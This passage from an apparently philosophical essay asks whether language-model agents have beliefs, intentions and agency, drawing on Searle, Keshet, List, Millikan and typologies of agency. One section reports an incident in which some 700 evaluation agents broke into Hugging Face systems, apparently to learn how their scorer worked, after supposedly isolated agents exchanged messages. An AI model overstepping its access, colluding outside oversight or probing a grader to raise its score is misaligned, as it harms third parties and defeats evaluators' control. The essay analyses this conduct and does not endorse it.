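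Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires. The best candidates for these are sentences in the memory stream, such as "You desire that the party goes well" for a desire. They check this against several theories. Some philosophers hold that wanting a party means being disposed to do whatever would bring the party about if your beliefs were true, and the planner's invitations fit this. For Dennett and Davidson, having beliefs and desires depends on whether they make sense of the behaviour, and without the goal of a party little would connect the planner's many conversations. Fodor requires internal states that have meaning and that cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the stored sentences qualify, because they are meaningful English and affect what the agent does. They accept that an agent would not have beliefs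 and desires, or would be a borderline case, on theories that require conscious experience, and perhaps also on theories that require an internal organisation like ours.

The application of Fodor's theory seems the weakest part of this argument. A sentence in a file has meaning, but so does a sentence in a printed book, the standard example of derived intentionality. To show that the agent has beliefs, we need a reason to think the sentence has meaning independently of how English speakers interpret it.

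One could look for that reason in how the loop uses the sentence. If the network wrote its notes in a code no human had ever used, and the agent still turned up at the party on the right day, no reader's interpretation could explain its success. We would have to say that something in the notes stood for the day of the party.

### Searle's room with tools

Moving from the network to the loop would not have changed John Searle's mind. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, he imagines a man who cannot read Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to which others. By following the rules, the man answers questions fluently, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. Critics often reply by moving from the part to the whole in the same way, arguing that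 the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese.

Tools change the example more than memory does. Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are connected only to other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. An agent with tools is not quite in that position. If it writes that a report is in a certain folder, then searches the folder and gets back "no such file", that result depends on what is in the folder and shows that the sentence was false. This connection to the folder is real whether or not anyone reads the error message, even if, as Searle could say, the message is just another string of symbols.

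Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses a thermometer to explain what he thinks is missing. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. The agent with the missing file has something more, since both its false sentence and the correction affect what it does next. This gives the system a use for the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong, though it falls short of understanding.

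### Sampling and choosing

Keshet argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. In his view, such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. He holds that language models lack both.

His title refers to how a model produces its next word. Suppose that after "I will" the network gives "ask" a probability of 0.6, "delete" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1. The software then draws one of these at random. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds:

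New probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 each is squared and rescaled, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of "ask" approaches 1. Keshet says a random draw adds variation but does not make the system the author of the result.

Keshet is right that random sampling is not choice. But engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and the system will still ask before it deletes. If anything in the system chooses, it is whatever makes "ask" more probable than "delete", and the argument about sampling does not apply to that. Keshet argues separately that models that reason in writing select answers by likelihood, consistency or some external score, and never recognise a reason as a reason. However, he does not say what a system would have to do to show that it recognised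 one. He also says that models learn from existing text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of learning by prediction but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own sampled outputs.

Keshet's point about commitment is better. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. This is a good reason to doubt that the network has commitments. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the loop has them, because an agent can record a promise in its notes, check later whether it has kept it and revise its plans if it has not. Keshet would reply that the note means nothing to the agent, but then his case depends on intrinsic intentionality, for which he relies mainly on Searle and Harnad.

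Even if Keshet's whole argument succeeds, it does not rule out a simpler kind of agency. A dog acts when it digs up a flower bed, although we do not hold it morally responsible.

### Evidence from inside the network

Facal reports that Hattiangadi, at the Montreal symposium, denied that language models have beliefs or desires. She does not accept that a model must have beliefs because it behaves as if it does. Her caution is reasonable because Barandiaran and Almendros's point about purposes also applies to beliefs: a perfect imitator of human writing would sound as if it had them even if it had none. Freire and colleagues call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

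The same caution does not apply to evidence from inside a network. Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered this record, the model's moves changed. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann for why this might happen more widely. An accurate map of the world helps with prediction, so training that rewards only prediction may still produce states that function as beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether it does as largely an empirical question.

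So far there is little evidence about what happens inside agents with tools. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence about what a system does, what information its internal states carry, and whether it uses that information. The evidence they found for language-model agents studied during interaction was almost all behavioural.

### Explanation as evidence

Keshet objects that success with Dennett's intentional stance shows only how we model a system. List's account can answer this objection because it treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares this to gravity, which we have reason to think is real because positing it explains so much. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive.

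List does not attribute choice to everything we can describe in terms of goals. We can explain a thermostat or a simple chess computer just as well without mentioning choice, so he sees no reason to do so. He thinks there would be a reason if a system were so complex that other explanations were practically impossible. This condition seems too weak by itself, since nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a storm, and storms are not agents. The explanation in terms of goals also has to work well.

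List requires an agent's goals and beliefs to make a difference to its actions. The agent should not perform an action without the relevant state, and it should perform that action in similar circumstances whenever it has the state. We can test this by experiment in a language-model agent. In Smallville, a researcher could delete the sentence about the party and run the town again. The stored goal would meet List's requirement if the invitations stopped, and if other agents began to send invitations when the researcher gave them the sentence. A plan that the agent wrote down and then ignored would not meet it.

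A positive result would still leave open whether the language model is only playing a role. Macbeth's ambition explains what he does in the play, and changing it would change the plot, but the ambition is not the actor's. Similarly, such an experiment could show at most that the agent's loop pursues a goal while it contains the sentence stating that goal. It could not show that the network has the same goal elsewhere.

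### Meaning without intentions

One can also attribute meaning to a model's sentences without first deciding whether the model has a mind. Ruth Millikan holds that linguistic forms have functions. On her account, a sentence that performs its function by corresponding to a state of affairs is about that state of affairs and can be true or false. Freire and colleagues explain that the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod applies this account to language models. He argues that the models produce words by exploiting a correspondence between their internal states and the world, so their sentences have what Millikan calls linguistic intentionality.

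If Grindrod is right, an agent that writes "I have deleted the file" when the file is still there has written something false. Freire and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model *meant* anything or has any mental states. The theory therefore allows the agent's reports to be judged true or false, but it does not help to decide whether the agent is lying, because lying requires an intention to deceive.

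### A test of functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, set aside both consciousness and aboutness. What they call functional intentionality is a pattern of behaviour like the one from which courts infer that a person intended something. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions and takes the average:

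Score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

P stands for purpose (keeping to a goal despite distractions), F for foresight about consequences, V for volition (starting subtasks without a prompt), T for temporal commitment (carrying on after interruptions) and C for the coherence of the system's actions and explanations. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Evaluators would set planning tasks, tool-use tasks and tasks with deliberate disruptions, and judge only the behaviour. Systems at higher levels would need closer human oversight.

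Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested any systems, and they describe the thresholds as provisional and the reliability of human scoring as unresolved. They illustrate the test with an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts, which they score at about 3.0, or level 3. Scoring one point lower on any one dimension would reduce this to 2.8, or level 2.

The average can also hide the most important differences between systems. A system that scored 3 on everything would be at level 3, and so would one that scored 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second would pursue its goal persistently and on its own initiative, without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend limiting long tasks and self-initiated tool use when foresight is low, which the average alone would not show.

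The test is better suited to a loop than to a network. Chiappetta and Mahari say that designers can lower temporal commitment by limiting a system's memory, or volition by restricting the actions it can start. Either change would alter the score without changing the network. The test complements the goal-directedness scores of Everitt and colleagues, which measure how fully a model uses its abilities, not how much initiative or persistence its designers allow it.

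### A motive for a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

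METR based this on the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. This evidence is much richer than a record of movements through a maze. However, written reasoning does not always reveal what produced an action, and an agent that reads other agents' messages may repeat a purpose stated in them without having arrived at it itself.

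An investigator could test the motive with the method that Ward and colleagues use to define intention. The investigator would run the agents in a sealed simulation and fully explain how the scorer worked before they started. If the agents then left outside systems alone, this would support METR's explanation. If they still broke in, they probably had some other reason, and the investigator would have to remove several possible reasons at once.

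Even a successful test would not fully explain the agents' purpose. Anscombe would go on to ask *why* they wanted to understand the scorer, and one possible answer is that they wanted a high score. Learning how the scorer worked and stealing the answers would then be two means to the same end. It is also unclear whether the motive belonged to each agent that joined in or to the group. If it belonged to the group, we would have to explain why some 500 agents did not take part.

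Searle and Keshet could accept METR's conclusion as a useful description and still deny that the agents literally wanted anything. Whether they did matters less to someone trying to prevent another break-in than whether the description predicts what the agents will do. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that were looking for the scorer.

### Kinds of agency and profiles of agents

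Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, observes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in recent incidents to any particular agent, whether the companies or the developers who set up the tests. He proposes asking what type of agency an AI system might have. His typology combines three distinctions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human.

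| Type of agency | Example | Status, according to Fourie |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult person | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation held responsible for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
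| Moral, collective, non-human | A corporation with moral obligations | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

The most useful of these distinctions is between moral and legal agency. Fourie ties moral agency to intention and thinks it unlikely that any AI system has it. Legal agency is a legal person's ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, intentionally or not. A newborn baby is a legal person but cannot sign a contract, while a corporation can. A legislature could therefore give an AI system some legal agency without deciding whether the system has beliefs. Fourie suggests considering this for systems whose behaviour we cannot adequately trace to a human decision, while still holding developers and owners responsible.

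The typology works less well for a group of agents. If we treated the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one agent, it would be collective and non-human. On the legal side, this would put the group in the same row as a corporation, which Fourie calls conventional, although no legal system recognises such a group. A corporation is conventional because of the law that established it, and the three distinctions do not capture that.

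Fourie's types also don't measure how capable a system is. For that he refers to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who profile systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Such a profile is more useful than a yes or no to someone deciding how closely to supervise a system. It can distinguish an agent that acts alone on one narrow task from one that can do almost anything but waits for approval, whereas Sebo's levels might put both at the same level. A court deciding whether a contract is valid still needs a yes or no.

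A profile can also mislead if it names only the model. The same network might have little autonomy in a chat window and a great deal in a loop that runs overnight with access to a company's files. The profile should therefore also specify the system's memory, tools and permissions, and a new one is needed whenever any of these changes.
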